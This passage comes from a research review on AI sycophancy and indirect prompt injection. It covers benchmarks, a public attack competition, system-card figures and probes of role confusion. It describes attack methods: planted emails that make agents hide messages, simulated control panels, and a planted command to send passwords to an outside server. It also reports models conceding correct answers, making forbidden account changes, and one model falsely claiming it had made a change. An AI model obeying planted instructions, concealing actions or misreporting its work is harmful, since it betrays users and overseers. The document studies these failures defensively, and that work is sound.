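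The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument. The textbook was real if the user was right and invented if the user was wrong, and the user never said what was in it. In a neutral control, the user only asked the model to double-check its answer.

The table gives results for plain disagreement and citations. Concession rates are percentages, d′ measures how well a model tells right users from wrong ones, and a negative c means the model concedes readily. The figures for plain disagreement include some conversations in which the user also claimed a role, such as student or manager.

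| Model | Plain: user wrong | Plain: user right | d′ | c | Citation: user wrong | Citation: user right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8 | 39.5 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14.0 | 69.7 | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0 | 46.0 | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14.0 | 66.7 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7 | 83.0 | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78.0 | 86.4 | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.5 | 83.9 | 0.85 | −0.56 | 80.7 | 90.5 | 0.44 | −1.08 |
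| Ministral 3 3B | 74.0 | 89.6 | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74.0 | 85.9 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3 | 79.1 | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97.3 | 92.7 | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8 | 99.1 | – | – | 96.0 | 98.0 | – | – |

The GPT-6 models discriminated best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. DeepSeek and the Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama conceded almost every time, so its d′ and c can't be interpreted. When asked to double-check, it changed only 4% of its correct answers, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it conceded.

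The GPT-6 models were good at telling users who were right from users who were wrong, but they still rejected more than half of the corrections from users who were right and simply disagreed. After a user had repeated the answer up to five times, GPT-6 Luna conceded to 82.6% of users who were right and 24.7% of those who were wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, persistence made the model more willing to concede (c fell from 0.92 to −0.13), but its ability to tell who was right stayed almost the same (d′ was 1.61). On these figures, GPT-6 Luna would end up with more correct answers after persistence than after plain disagreement only if more than about 36% of the objecting users were right.

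### Did the models recognise good corrections?

A positive d′ might only mean that models hold their wrong answers less firmly than their right ones, and the neutral control offers some evidence on this. GPT-6 Luna changed 2.8% of its wrong answers when asked only to double-check, but when a user disagreed and named the right answer, it adopted that answer 46.0% of the time. Seeing the right answer may have let the model confirm something it had failed to find by itself. But disagreement is also a stronger push than a request to double-check, and weakly held answers would change first under any push. An experimenter could separate these explanations by pushing the model from one wrong answer to another, but Basta and colleagues always proposed the right answer when a model had been wrong.

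In the control, where Ministral 8B was asked to double-check its answers, it changed 33.3% of the wrong ones and 4.0% of the right ones, a d′ of 1.29. Its d′ was lower under all four kinds of pressure, between 0.44 and 0.85. The two situations aren't fully comparable, because changing a wrong answer doesn't always mean finding the right one. Still, the model distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones fairly well when left to re-examine them, and less well when told what to conclude. One would expect this of a model that follows whatever is in its context.

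More reasoning had little effect on discrimination here. Luna Pro's d′ was close to Luna's under every kind of pressure. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Luna Pro also receives hidden instructions from its provider.

### Textbooks that don't exist

When users cited a book, both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models conceded more readily (lower c). DeepSeek and all three Ministral models became worse at telling right users from wrong ones (lower d′). DeepSeek conceded to 97.3% of wrong users who cited invented books and 92.7% of right users who cited real ones, though this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

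Basta and colleagues are too strict in holding that a vigilant agent should give no weight to credentials or citations it can't check. They reason that anyone can type them, but a citation is still some evidence if people who are right cite textbooks more often than people who are wrong. So a somewhat lower c when users cite sources is not clearly a mistake.

The loss of discrimination is harder to defend. Users who were right cited standard works such as *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, while users who were wrong cited books that don't exist. A model that recognised the famous titles had an extra clue to who was right, so its d′ should have risen, but no model's d′ did. Because users cited real books only for right answers, the experiment can't show how models would respond to a real book cited for a wrong answer.

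### Does sounding sure help?

Four people rated how much pressure each statement placed on the recipient. The statements ranged from "I disagree with that" to claims such as being a recognised authority on the subject. Stronger statements made Ministral 14B more likely to concede and both GPT-6 models less likely to, with no clear effect on the other four models. When the pressure rose over three turns, models were almost always most likely to concede on the first turn.

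Forceful wording also added little in other experiments. In 2023, Laban and colleagues found that "I don't think so, are you sure?" made models change 57% of their answers, compared with 47% when the user also mentioned a PhD in linguistics. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, plain repetition worked slightly better than fallacies or emotional appeals. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that models that interpret images reasoned more sycophantically after a bare statement of the wrong answer than after an appeal to authority or consensus. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that when the pressure came from other participants in a discussion, expressing certainty was less persuasive than a plain statement in at least 21 of 23 models.

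*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) appears to contradict this. In its tests of 56 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, users overturned 17% of correct answers when they were "very unsure" and 47% when they were "very sure". The two findings probably cover different ranges of user confidence. Even the weakest statements that Basta and colleagues used were unhedged, so their experiment compares firm disagreement with firmer disagreement. Hedging seems to make models less likely to yield, as it should if people who admit doubt are wrong more often, while emphasis beyond a plain statement seems to add little.

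The models differ as well. De Marez and colleagues tested mostly small models and measured the probabilities they assigned to two answer options, without letting them reason first. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a study of 16 open-weight models, likewise found that some ways of expressing a belief are consistently more persuasive than others, and that larger models and those trained to follow instructions are less swayed by context.

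### Weak knowledge or strong pressure?

A model can give up a correct answer because it was barely confident in it, or because pressure moves it unusually far. De Marez and colleagues separate these causes with a quantity they call the truth margin, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the true answer and to one false alternative:

S = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The margin is positive when the model favours the truth. If the margin is S₀ before the user speaks and the user's message reduces it by D, the model changes its answer when D is greater than S₀. The three invented models below show how two different improvements can have the same effect.

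| Model | Margin before | Reduction | Margin after | Probability of true answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and easily moved | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| Sure but easily moved | 4 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| Unsure but hard to move | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

A test that counts changed answers can't distinguish the last two models, even though they would behave differently under stronger pressure or on a subject the second of them knew less well.

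The researchers kept only questions on which a model initially favoured the correct answer. When an expert endorsed the false answer, models abandoned 55% of these correct answers, compared with 46% when a random person endorsed it and 21% when a majority did. When a user stated an identity, such as professor or child, without endorsing an answer, models changed fewer than 1% of their answers.

The researchers then compared 23 pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On the same questions, tuning cut the share of overturned answers from 23.3% to 16.3%, mostly by raising the margin. Tuned models express much more extreme preferences, so to compare the models fairly, the researchers measured changes in units of each model's own spread of margins. Tuning raised the margin by 1.10 standard deviations. It changed how far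 pressure moved the models by 0.15, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The benefit was unreliable in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, some of which became much easier to sway.

These assistants resist pressure mainly because they are more confident, not because they are better at dismissing bad reasons. De Marez and colleagues point out that training a model to be less overconfident might therefore make it easier to talk out of a correct answer. They left out questions the model initially got wrong, so their results don't show whether tuning also makes models stick to wrong answers. If it does, some of the improvement is a general reluctance to concede, and the models may be no better at telling correct users from mistaken ones.

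Yang and colleagues made a similar distinction by checking whether each model could solve a problem when nobody was arguing with it. On the hard puzzle questions, models conceded in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the problem and in 3.5% when they could. With reasoning set to maximum, the concession rates of the two models tested fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero on these questions. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the term "true sycophancy" only for cases in which a model answers correctly by itself and then gives in.

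When a model can't solve a problem, deferring to a confident user may be sensible. Deferring was always a mistake in this experiment, but the model could not have detected that, and in ordinary use a confident user may well have the right answer. It is harder to justify a model giving up an answer it can work out itself.

### Does training on human preferences cause it?

Sharma and colleagues offered what became the standard explanation for sycophancy. Developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a preference model to predict their choices, and train the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree.

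To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and estimated how each feature affected which response people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of their preference, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses. In a test on 266 misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a response that agreed with the user above one that corrected them 95% of the time. That comparison favoured agreement, because the researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. The model usually scored corrections higher when they explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45%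 of the time.

This training increased only some kinds of sycophancy in the assistant. The model was already sycophantic when the training began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

Two later studies weaken the explanation further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three human preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. People somewhat preferred responses that validated the user, but ties were common, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example conversations developers use in an earlier stage of training. The preference data were not consistently more sycophantic, as measured by a pattern of internal model activity associated with sycophancy. Both results count against a simple version of the idea, raised by Guo and colleagues,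 that training rewards agreement with any source equally. Data that mostly reward agreement with users who are right could even teach a model to distinguish, to some extent, between users who are right and users who are wrong.

### Conceding an answer and breaking a rule

An agent can do more damage by acting on a user's demand than by agreeing with a claim. In their second study, Basta and colleagues had the same seven models act as support agents for an invented company. The agent could change the e-mail address on a customer's account, send a verification code or pass the case to a human. Its instructions allowed it to change the address only if a system note reported valid verification. The user then claimed authority, said that others agreed, cited a source or repeated the demand.

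GPT-6 Luna, Luna Pro, DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral 14B never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each. They acted on at least 98% of verified requests, so they weren't just refusing everyone. Llama followed the rule even though it had given up nearly every correct answer under pressure.

The smaller Ministral models failed in different ways. The 3B model made 58 forbidden changes in 672 conversations, counting only scenarios it had handled correctly without pressure. Of the 58 changes, 45 followed a claim of authority, a tactic that succeeded 36% of the time. The 8B model rarely made a forbidden change, but it refused half of the verified requests. In a fifth of verified conversations, it told the customer that it had changed the address when it hadn't. It had failed in every scenario even without pressure, so its problem was the task, not the user's insistence.

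Models may have given in more on answers than on actions because the rule was much easier to check. A single line in the context showed whether verification had succeeded, whereas a model that doubts its answer to a graduate-level science question has to work through the problem again. The puzzle results fit this explanation, since models gave in more often when the user's claim was harder to check.

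The two situations also differ in who has authority. The company's rule was in the system instructions, which outrank the user, and those instructions told the agent to trust the verification note. When a model answers a science question, no comparable instruction supports its answer. A model trained to follow the instruction hierarchy could therefore refuse a forbidden action and still believe anything the user says.

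Rules learned in training may offer similar protection. Yang and colleagues argue that training models to be truthful and neutral explains why they rarely invented a figure or took sides on a contested policy for the user. The models usually did endorse a user's personal choice. It is also more reasonable to defer to people about their own lives than about tax policy, so training doesn't explain all of the difference.

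The five models may have had a perfect record as support agents simply because the pressure on them made little sense. The researchers reused the claims from the first study, so a customer might claim to be a board-certified specialist and then ask for a new e-mail address, although medical credentials have no bearing on who owns the account. A real fraudster would pose as a supervisor or explain why the code never arrived. All the conversations also came from 30 scenarios built on one template. The results show that the models can apply an explicit rule when the deciding fact is clearly visible, which is easier than most of what support agents do.

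The experiments changed the task, the source of the rule and the relevance of the pressure at once, so they can't show which mattered most. Researchers could find out by putting a trusted note with the correct answer into the question-answering test, or by making the support agent judge an ambiguous document.

Even a model that never breaks a rule can do harm by conceding a fact. In the valve example, a buyer who insists on 16 bar might persuade an agent to order valves that fail at that pressure, and no policy would forbid the order. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent may carry an unverified concession into its later steps. With memory, the concession can also affect later conversations. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) tested models with users who held plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals, and found that systems which store users' beliefs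 over time make models systematically more sycophantic.

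## How often do agents obey instructions planted in what they read?

A user has at least some authority over an agent, but a web page or e-mail has none unless the user delegates it. Anyone who writes one can still put commands in it. The newest agents obey such commands in fewer than 1% of attempts in most of their developers' tests, but an attacker who keeps trying still succeeds on some tasks. These rates measure only how often agents obey commands they should ignore, not whether they follow embedded instructions when they should.

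Suppose a cook asks an agent to turn a recipe page into a shopping list for six people. The page lists ingredients for three, tells readers to double everything for six, and adds in small print that AI assistants must answer in rhyme. The small print is an *indirect* prompt injection, because the agent finds the instruction in material it reads. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction.

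A good agent copies the ingredients, doubles the quantities and writes an ordinary list. Because "double everything" is also a command, the task tests whether the agent can tell which instructions serve the cook's request.

### From fixed tests to attackers who adapt

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) formally distinguished direct from indirect injection. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. It pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, and the attacker's text reaches the agent while it works. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

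Testing an agent on a fixed set of attacks can make it look safer than it is, because a real attacker can study its defences and write a new attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) tested defences against attacks adapted to them. The work included a contest with ten models and five defences, in which people wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's.

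*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that adaptive attacks like these easily bypass defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic retired one benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests because recent models had reached the top of their scales (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

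### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues report on a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%).

Each scenario showed participants a transcript of an agent at work, with one blank for them to fill. In one scenario, a user asks the agent which e-mails are urgent, and the participant writes the text of a marketing e-mail in the same inbox. The participant tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it.

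Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer didn't reveal this, so the models obeyed more often than these rates indicate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases. More robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts.

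But the conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation, knew which action they had to trigger and could revise their text after seeing the agent's response. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, slightly more than half the rate for Gemini. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

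The most successful kind of attack imitated the model's own reasoning, but it succeeded 4.3% of the time, not far above the average. Another kind presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. It worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time against the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A model's score on a fixed set of attacks therefore depends heavily on which models the attacks were written for.

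### Figures for the newest models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The table gives detailed results for Claude Opus 5, with reasoning switched on, and for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September.

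| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards outside the model | Successful attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 15 | Off | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | Off | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | On | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | Off | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | On | 0.25% | 1 of 14 scenarios |
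| Opus 5, browser | 10 | Off | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | On | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Astra, Gray Swan attacks | 15 | On, apparently | – | 8.5% |
| Astra, OpenAI's own attacks | – | Not stated | 0.21% | – |

In the computer-use tests, the agent operates a graphical interface as a person would. The safeguards are separate programs that inspect what the agent reads before it acts. In the browser test, another program also blocks actions that look dangerous.

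The two Gray Swan results can't be compared directly because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used a different set of 1,810. The attack success rate against an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 20.0% on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's. OpenAI also tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra, while Opus 5 had no outside safeguards. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's set, and Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but confirming it would require testing both models on the same attacks.

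Astra improved far more on OpenAI's own attacks than on Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a rate of 3.77% for Sol on OpenAI's indirect tests, about 18 times Astra's 0.21%. The two sets of tests measure success differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's attacks in its internal tests, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker in particular.

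Anthropic's coding figure may instead be low because the attacking program learned from earlier models, in the same 40 scenarios, before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 might have succeeded more often.

A model that resists attacks in one setting can be vulnerable to them in another. Claude Mythos 5 was among the most robust models in the coding test, where attacks against it succeeded 0.45% of the time without outside safeguards. In the browser test, they succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and never with them. Reasoning also had no consistent effect. It lowered the success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

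Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of its results in graphical computer use. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to injection but gave no number, according to VentureBeat, and no rate for the newer Gemini 4 Argon appears to be public.

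### How a low rate grows

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.0% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 7.2% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 37% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on Anthropic's set, which would give 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. In the coding test, a single-attempt rate of 0.56% would give at least one success within 200 attempts in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13.

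The formula overestimates because it assumes that every scenario is equally hard. In the computer-use test without safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. If attempts there are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries.

Older models show the same pattern at higher rates. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts.

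Attackers can target many agents instead of trying the same one repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying the instructions planted in it, 20 will obey on average, even if the outcomes aren't independent. But the 0.2% comes from attacks that Anthropic selected because they worked on many models, in scenarios whose details the attackers knew. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know exactly how their target works, and that repeated attempts make attackers easier to detect.

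No attack got past the safeguards in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios are a random sample of browsing tasks, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of tasks. An attacker may also choose which tasks to target rather than take them at random.

### Planted instructions on the public web

The danger also depends on how often agents come across planted instructions. In a study published in 2026, Google looked for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. It searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches, according to SecurityWeek. It found pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, attempts to keep AI agents away or influence search rankings, and some malicious attacks.

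Most of the instructions planted in web pages seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing pranks, according to a Google post quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work because they were so simple. Google did not find site owners using the advanced methods described in recent research.

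The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is fast growth, but the percentage doesn't show how common the attacks are, since the count could have risen from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Google's search probably missed some attacks. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login or forbid crawling, and Google left social media for a later study. A search for known patterns can also miss new ones, which a skilled attacker would use. A web archive doesn't include private e-mails or shared files, but an agent with access to an inbox reads messages from anyone who knows the address.

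Attackers also don't always need their own website. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a site's contributors, as well as its owners, can embed instructions in it. A trustworthy site may therefore carry a planted command in a comment or review.

### Rejecting instructions the agent should follow

Google's early searches returned an overwhelming number of false matches, many of them in research papers. An agent that treated every such passage as an attack might refuse to summarise a paper on prompt injection. Even text that is addressed to AI systems may be useful, such as a note on where to find the current version of a manual.

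The more harmful mistake is to reject instructions that the user told the agent to follow. For example, programmers often ask an agent to install software by following the set-up steps in the software's documentation, which a stranger wrote.

The attack success rates above don't count this error. OpenAI says its training strengthens resistance to malicious instructions while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but attack success rates measure only the resistance. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, but those requests came from the user, not from a document.

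The measures introduced earlier show why the omission matters. H is the share of authorised embedded instructions that an agent follows, and F is the share of planted ones it obeys. The three agents below are invented.

| Agent | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 95% | 0.2% | 4.52 | +0.62 |
| Suspicious | 30% | 0.2% | 2.35 | +1.70 |
| Less guarded | 95% | 2% | 3.70 | +0.20 |

On a test that contains only attacks, the discerning and suspicious agents score the same, although the suspicious one doesn't carry out most of the set-up steps its user asked for. The less guarded agent ranks last, even though it is better than the suspicious one at telling trustworthy messages from untrustworthy ones.

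AgentDojo partly tests whether agents can tell trustworthy messages from untrustworthy ones, because it checks whether an agent completes the user's task as well as whether it obeys planted instructions. An agent that ignored every document would fail any task that depended on one. But a task may require only information from a document, such as the date of a meeting, which an agent can use without following any instruction.

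A better test would keep the document the same and change the request. The user would ask the agent to carry out a set of installation steps in one trial and only to summarise the same steps in another. In a harder version, the user would ask for the installation both times, but one copy of the file would include an extra step that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. The agent would have to skip that step and carry out the rest.

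## Why do agents mistake planted text for a legitimate instruction?

One likely reason is that models judge who wrote a piece of text mostly by how it sounds, and only weakly by its role tag. A model can then give a command on a web page the same authority as a user's request because it reads like one. Researchers have found this confusion inside several open-weight models. It is less certain that the confusion causes agents to obey planted commands, and outside researchers can't look for it inside the newest commercial models.

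### Perceiving the source or recognising the attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent could resist the hidden command to e-mail the buyer's price list. It could recognise that the sentence came from the browser tool and so treat it as information, whatever its content. Or it could recognise a request to send private data to a stranger as a familiar kind of attack.

Only perceiving the source carries over to new attacks. Suppose the planted sentence instead tells the agent to round every pressure rating up to the next multiple of five. This doesn't resemble a well-known attack, so an agent that relies on recognizing known attacks may obey. An agent that perceives the source would ignore the sentence for the same reason it ignored the e-mail command.

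Recognition can also make an agent refuse legitimate requests. If the buyer asks it to send the price list to a new customer, the request looks much like the attack. Making the agent warier of such requests raises c, but doesn't help it tell the buyer's request from the supplier's.

An agent could also check whether a command serves the user's request, which would catch the rounding instruction. But it must first know which text is the user's request, so this check also depends on recognizing where text comes from.

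A model could know that a command came from a web page and still obey it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes wrongly treating untrusted text as an instruction from wrongly letting it override instructions with more authority.

### The same words in a different role

A simple test of whether roles matter is to move the same words from one role to another and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into a definition. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. If s is the task, d the data and x an extra request, the model's separation score is the average of:

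D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))

D measures how much the model's outputs differ when x moves from the data to the instructions. A model that simply joins its two inputs scores zero.

The researchers estimated separation by checking a model's answers to requests that have a one-word answer. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the text ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has followed the request. The practical score considers only the requests that a model answers when they are among the instructions, and is the share of these that it doesn't answer when they are in the data. A model can't do well by recognising an attack, because the question about crows is harmless.

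The nine models, none newer than 2024, scored between 13% and 73%. Fine-tuning raised the average of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also made them less likely to answer the request when it was a real instruction. The published scores allow a rough calculation of d′ and c from H, how often a model follows the request when it is given as an instruction, and F, how often it follows the request when it appears in the data. The scores leave out cases in which a model answered only when the request was in the data, so the calculation gives a minimum for F and a maximum for d′.

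| Model | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 83% | 66% | 0.55 | −0.69 |
| GPT-4, prompt that marks the data | 97% | 5% | 3.52 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain prompt | 86% | 60% | 0.84 | −0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 52% | 1% | 2.44 | +1.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain prompt | 83% | 46% | 1.06 | −0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 17% | 1% | 1.31 | +1.63 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's separation score from 44% to 93%, but mainly by making the model ignore the request wherever it appeared. Llama 3 also followed the request less often after fine-tuning, but it got much better at distinguishing instructions from data.

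GPT-4 improved most, and needed only a prompt that marked the data and told it never to follow instructions in that data. Its result with the plain prompt may not have been much of a failure, because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user message, where models normally receive instructions. GPT-4 also helped generate the test examples, which may have given it an advantage.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models conflicting instructions. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five, or the reverse. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the system's demand and not the user's in only 9.6 to 45.8% of cases on average, although they followed a demand at least 75% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. What a demand asked for often mattered more than whether it came from the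 system or the user. For example, all six models preferred lower case to capitals when neither had priority.

These results don't show whether the models failed to perceive the roles or perceived them and ignored the ranking, though the responses that mentioned the conflict offer a hint. In these, Llama 3.1 70B followed the user's demand alone 37.7% of the time and the system's demand alone 30.7% of the time, so noticing the conflict wasn't enough to make it respect the ranking. GPT-4o followed the user's demand alone only 0.7% of the time.

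### Role probes

Ye and colleagues used probes, as Pradhan and Goley did for impossible statistics, to find out from a model's activations which role it assigns to text. They trained the probe on 250 passages of ordinary web text, with five copies of each, tagged as system text, user text, the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and tool output. The copies of a passage have identical words, so the probe can learn only how the tags change the activations. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn the writing style instead of the effect of the tag. For each token, the trained probe estimates the probability of each role.

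The researchers applied the probe to a conversation in which a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, discussed growing tomatoes. They tested the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with user tags around all of it. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to each part's original role.

| Tags | Model's reasoning | User's messages | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
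| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| Everything tagged as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the probe still identified the model's reasoning as reasoning and gave only a 2% probability that it was user text. If tags determined the perceived role, the model's reasoning and answers would have scored close to zero in that row.

This was a single conversation, but a larger test on four models gave similar results. When the researchers put users' messages from 200 conversations inside tool tags, the messages still registered as user text with an average probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model. The probability that they registered as tool output never exceeded 20%. An agent faces the same situation when a web page contains a command that sounds like its user.

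The probe learned to distinguish the tags on neutral web text, so the tags do affect the model's activations, although style outweighs them when the two conflict. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the activations, is therefore too strong. Other parts of the activations may also carry information about the source that this probe doesn't use.

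Some evidence suggests that models represent whether a command is authorised. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same command in two kinds of user message, one asking the model to execute it and the other asking for a summary of a note that contained it. A probe distinguished the two with an area under the curve of about 0.92, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. But the user's wording showed what the command was for, so the model didn't have to rely on a tag.

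Role confusion may also help explain Geng and colleagues' results in *Control Illusion*. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registered as system text even without a tag, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began 100 tokens later scored only 5% as system text. Ye and colleagues tested 160 prompts based on those in *Control Illusion* and found that the balance between system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74.

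### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion predicts successful attacks by running 1,000 trials in which a gpt-oss-20b agent had to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same planted command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. Only the text around the command varied. Some versions attributed it to the user, others to a tool, and others to nobody.

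The researchers scored how strongly the command registered as user text before the agent responded. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest-scoring group. Even among versions that attributed the command to the same role, a score 10 percentage points higher predicted about 1.8 times the odds of success. In a separate experiment, attacks succeeded more often when the model mistook outside text for its own reasoning.

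This correlation alone doesn't show that the confusion causes obedience. Charles Ye, the paper's first author, defends the causal claim in forum replies posted as charlescye. He argues that obedience can't have caused the confusion, because the researchers measured the confusion first, and that the command's content can't explain the difference, because the command was always the same. Any other cause would have to vary with real role tags, respond to false claims about the source and affect whether the model obeys. Ye argues that anything that did all three would be the perceived role itself, or part of it.

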